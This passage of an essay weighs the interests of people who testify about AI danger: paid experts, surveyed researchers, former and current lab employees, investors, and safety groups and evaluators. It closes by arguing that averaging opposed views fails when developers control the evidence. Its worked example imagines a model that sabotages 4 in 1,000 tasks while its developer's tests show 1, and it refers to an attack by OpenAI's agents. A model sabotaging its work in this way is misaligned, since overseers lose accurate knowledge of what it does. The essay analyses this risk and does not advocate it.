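A judge deciding how dangerous a model was would depend on witnesses, and nearly all of them would have something to gain. At the OpenAI trial, Musk's lawyers paid the computer scientist Stuart Russell $5,000 an hour to testify as an expert, Ortutay and O'Brien reported. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because he sells AI should also ask whether the fee affects Russell's, and whether similar interests affect the claims of the professors, former employees, investors and charities on every side of the dispute.

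The fee is less of a problem than the way lawyers choose experts. Expert witnesses earn the same rate whether their side wins or loses, and Russell had published a book about the danger in 2019, years before Musk sued. But if nine experts in ten thought a risk was negligible, a lawyer could still call the tenth, who would be sincere. A jury therefore learns very little from an expert's agreement with the side that hired him, though it can learn more from his reasons, because the other side's lawyers can question him about them.

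### What AI researchers think

Surveying everyone in a field can avoid this problem. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published by AI Impacts in September 2026, reports the results of a 2024 survey. AI Impacts is a research project on the future of AI led by Katja Grace. The respondents had all published at leading AI venues. Most were academics with no company affiliation, according to Alexander.

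The main question on extinction was what probability respondents put on future AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment ...". Over half gave at least 10%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the share in 2023 was between 38% and 51%, depending on the version of the question. These figures are not estimates of extinction alone, because they would also include respondents who expected people to survive under the permanent control of machines.

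AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods mentions tens of thousands of invitations in 2024. The survey received 1,580 replies, a response rate of at most about 8%, compared with 15% in 2023. Worried researchers may have been more likely to answer, since people who choose to take part can differ from everyone else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median answer between 40% and 60% to nearly the same question. The median among researchers in 2023 was 5%.

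In an online discussion of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano asked critics how large they thought this bias was, and gave the example that worried researchers might be three times as likely to reply. If that were true in 2024, and half of those who replied gave at least 10%, then about a quarter of all invited researchers would give at least 10%. For that share to be below a tenth, worried researchers would have to be more than nine times as likely to reply.

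AI Impacts has some evidence that the bias is smaller than that. Its 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It paid participants, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had barely thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer as the rest. But fewer people replied in 2024, so the bias could be larger that year.

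The percentages are unreliable. AI Impacts cites a 2023 experiment in which people gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower when asked for odds of "1 in X" and given examples such as death by lightning. AI Impacts knows of only one such result, but it is a reason not to treat 10% as a measurement of how large the danger is. The survey is still good evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously.

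AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has interests too. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism of the survey's links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that ranks AI among the most serious threats to humanity. AI Impacts answers that such work is easy to fund, so it has little reason to please donors. Readers can look for bias themselves by examining the questions and a published reanalysis of the 2023 data.

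Another survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), asked researchers in mid-2024 to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use. This is compatible with the previous survey's result, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about fraud or propaganda, which are happening already. The paper reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and the 4,260 responses analysed came from about 4% of the people invited.

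Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, adds that the 3% figure was about the same in universities and in industry. AI Impacts also found in 2023 that both groups' medians were at least 5%. If fear of extinction were mainly a sales technique, people in industry should express more of it. (This is a rough test, since most of them don't work for frontier developers.)

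A researcher's employer seems to matter more on narrower questions. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from universities and frontier developers. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. The company researchers may be less sceptical because they see new models first, or because the value of their shares depends on such growth.

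Academics also have a reputation to protect. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic's account of a meeting on the subject, AI researchers once earned a bad reputation by promising too much, and the field became much more cautious about predictions. A professor who fears looking foolish has a reason to understate both what AI will do and how dangerous it will be.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, are the best-known researchers to have warned about AI's dangers. Hinton has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 50%. He worked for Google for ten years and left in 2023 so that he could speak freely, so Alexander is wrong to write that neither man was affiliated with a major AI company. Bengio now runs LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build safer AI. Its donors include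 Jaan Tallinn, who also led Anthropic's first big funding round.

Neither man needs the public to believe Anthropic, and both could earn far more by working for a developer. But they have known each other for decades, and both spoke out in 2023 after seeing the same new models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers would be. LeCun, who had much the same training and saw the same models, disagrees with them.

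Their warnings may also have influenced the researchers who answered in 2024, but can't explain why, in 2016, AI Impacts' respondents already gave a median probability of 5% to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Anthropic's and OpenAI's marketing can't explain it either, because Anthropic did not exist then and OpenAI was only a few months old.

### People who left, and people who stayed

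When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company required departing staff to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he had about $2 million at stake. After journalists reported the terms, OpenAI dropped them and said it would not take anyone's vested shares. His refusal is still a costly signal, because he expected to lose the money when he refused. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions too, according to Alexander.

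Very few people would give up $2 million to say something they didn't believe, so Kokotajlo's sacrifice suggests that he is sincere, but it doesn't show that he is right. Sincere people disagree widely about AI. Kokotajlo puts the chance that it kills everyone at about 80%. In *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, Maxwell (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, puts it at about 10% within ten years and says that current risks are low.

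His forecasts are better evidence of his judgement. In April 2025 he and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised the estimate to 75%. They were grading their own predictions, but other people could check them too.

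By August 2026, Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would surpass the best human AI researchers before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all, including Kokotajlo, now thought this likely in 2027. The $2 million Kokotajlo risked in 2024 is not evidence for one date over the other.

Resignations also come from the most worried employees, so one resignation reveals little about the rest. If one in a thousand of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees would resign in public alarm even if its models were harmless, about five would do so. Coxon's account of what he saw is therefore more useful than the fact that he left. He had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge quantities of data, for three years at the two companies. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives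 and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but expressed fear in private. If he is right, these people were understating their fears in public rather than hyping the danger.

Former employees can acquire new interests. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, now campaigns to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its donors would presumably lose interest if he decided the danger was small. Other people belong to several groups at once. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, founded a safety nonprofit and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In September he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI very soon (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

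Current employees know the most and have the strongest reasons to keep quiet. Their shares would lose value in a scandal, and confidentiality agreements stop them from publishing test results. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its severance agreements had forbidden criticism of the company, and said it would not enforce those clauses. California's SB 53 now protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, but not employees who post about them on X.

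Many staff nevertheless speak about the danger in general. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support work on ways to slow automated AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, so junior staff probably took little risk by signing. The statement attributes the problem to competitive pressure on every company and does not criticise any employer.

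Few AI company employees have criticised their own company's safeguards by name. This is only weak evidence that the safeguards work, because most employees would probably keep quiet either way.

### People who gain if the warnings fail

In November 2025 the *New York Times* reported that David Sacks, who made his career as a technology investor, had kept at least 449 investments in companies with ties to AI while advising President Trump on the subject. Sacks disputed the article. Rules that slow AI development could make such investments less valuable, so he has a commercial motive for calling the warnings a racket, much as Anthropic may have one for giving them. But readers can judge his case against a powerful federal agency without trusting him, because it is an argument about China and the concentration of power.

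LeCun says he isn't worried, and Alexander points out that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. LeCun has long argued that language models are a dead end, and his company is developing a different kind of AI. If he persuades investors that today's leading models can never become superintelligent, he makes his rivals look less dangerous and his own approach more promising. He was saying much the same before he founded the company, though he worked for Meta for most of that time. Like Amodei's debate in 2013, these earlier statements are good evidence that he means what he says.

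Companies that publish or distribute models' weights gain if legislators ignore safety warnings, because a strict law could put them out of business. But they can still be good witnesses. Hugging Face's records of the attack by OpenAI's agents were useful regardless of what Hugging Face wanted from Congress.

The people with the least at stake are not always the most accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that interpreting a company leader's "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well.

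Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on AI risk, and he included his own forecasts in the comparison. The predictions he scored were about AI's abilities, and company leaders could be right about what their models will do but wrong about whether anyone can control them. Even so, someone who had always believed the forecaster with the least to gain would have been badly misled about how fast AI would advance.

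### Safety groups and their donors

Organisations that work on AI safety need donors to believe in the danger, which gives them a reason to exaggerate it. They may also have a reason to soften their criticism of Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, who organised the MisAnthropic Statement, has said that some groups feared losing funding if they signed.

This fear is plausible, because many of Anthropic's shareholders might give to such groups. The founders have pledged to give away holdings worth more than $120 billion at the 4 December share price. Even 1% of that would be a very large sum for a field of mostly small nonprofits. A safety group can therefore gain by warning about AI but lose by calling Anthropic dangerous, which is a reason to discount its warnings somewhat and take its criticism of Anthropic more seriously.

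Hendrycks's own account also deserves some skepticism. He has an interest in explaining why more groups didn't sign, and he has advised Musk's xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, for a salary of $1 a year. To confirm his account, the groups he described would have to admit publicly that they had kept quiet for money.

Evaluators such as METR depend on donors who worry about AI, which could lead them to overstate the danger. They also depend on companies that can refuse them access, which could lead them to soften their criticism. METR risked its access when it harshly criticised Anthropic's risk report, so that criticism deserves more weight than praise would. METR's testimony is also more valuable than most because its staff have seen evidence that other outsiders haven't.

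### Do opposed interests cancel out?

If companies, sceptics and safety groups exaggerate in different directions, a reader might hope to find the truth somewhere in the middle. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed when this sort of hope is justified in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). In their model, people with opposing interests can withhold evidence but can't forge it. Whenever a decision-maker is about to make a mistake, someone it would hurt can produce the evidence to correct her. She can reach the right answer even if she is naive about everyone's motives, provided that those who want to correct her have the evidence.

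Averaging opinions also requires people to make their mistakes independently. If 100 forecasters were each typically wrong by 20 percentage points, in unrelated directions, their average would typically be wrong by only 2. But if the same misleading report had pushed each of them 10 points too low, the average would stay about 10 points too low however many forecasters were added.

People who disagree about AI often rely on the same reports. Kokotajlo is a fierce critic of the AI industry, but the forecast he and his colleagues made in November depends heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR based that estimate partly on private data that Anthropic had chosen to share.

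The middle position can be badly wrong in such cases. Suppose a model sabotages its work in 4 of every 1,000 tasks, but its developer publishes tests in which it did so in 1 of every 1,000. A critic suspects that the company has hidden something and doubles the figure to 2. An enthusiast thinks the tests were unrealistically hard and halves it to 0.5. The midpoint of their estimates is 1.25, less than a third of the true rate.

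Safety groups, rival companies and most officials have no right to demand a developer's test results, unlike the two sides in a lawsuit, who can demand documents from each other. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of national security experts, includes a warning that policymakers rely too much on what the industry tells them.

This means that the mistakes most likely to last are the ones that suit the developer. If a regulator overestimates the danger of an unreleased model, a developer that wants to release it can show her the tests. If she underestimates the danger, the safety groups would like to correct her but don't have the tests. A developer that gained from alarm would leave an overestimate uncorrected, and Sacks and LeCun wouldn't have the evidence to correct it either.

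Opposed interests are more useful when both sides can examine the same thing. Anthropic and its competitor Aisle could both examine the code in which Mythos had found flaws, but no competitor has been able to examine Anthropic's unreleased Model 2.
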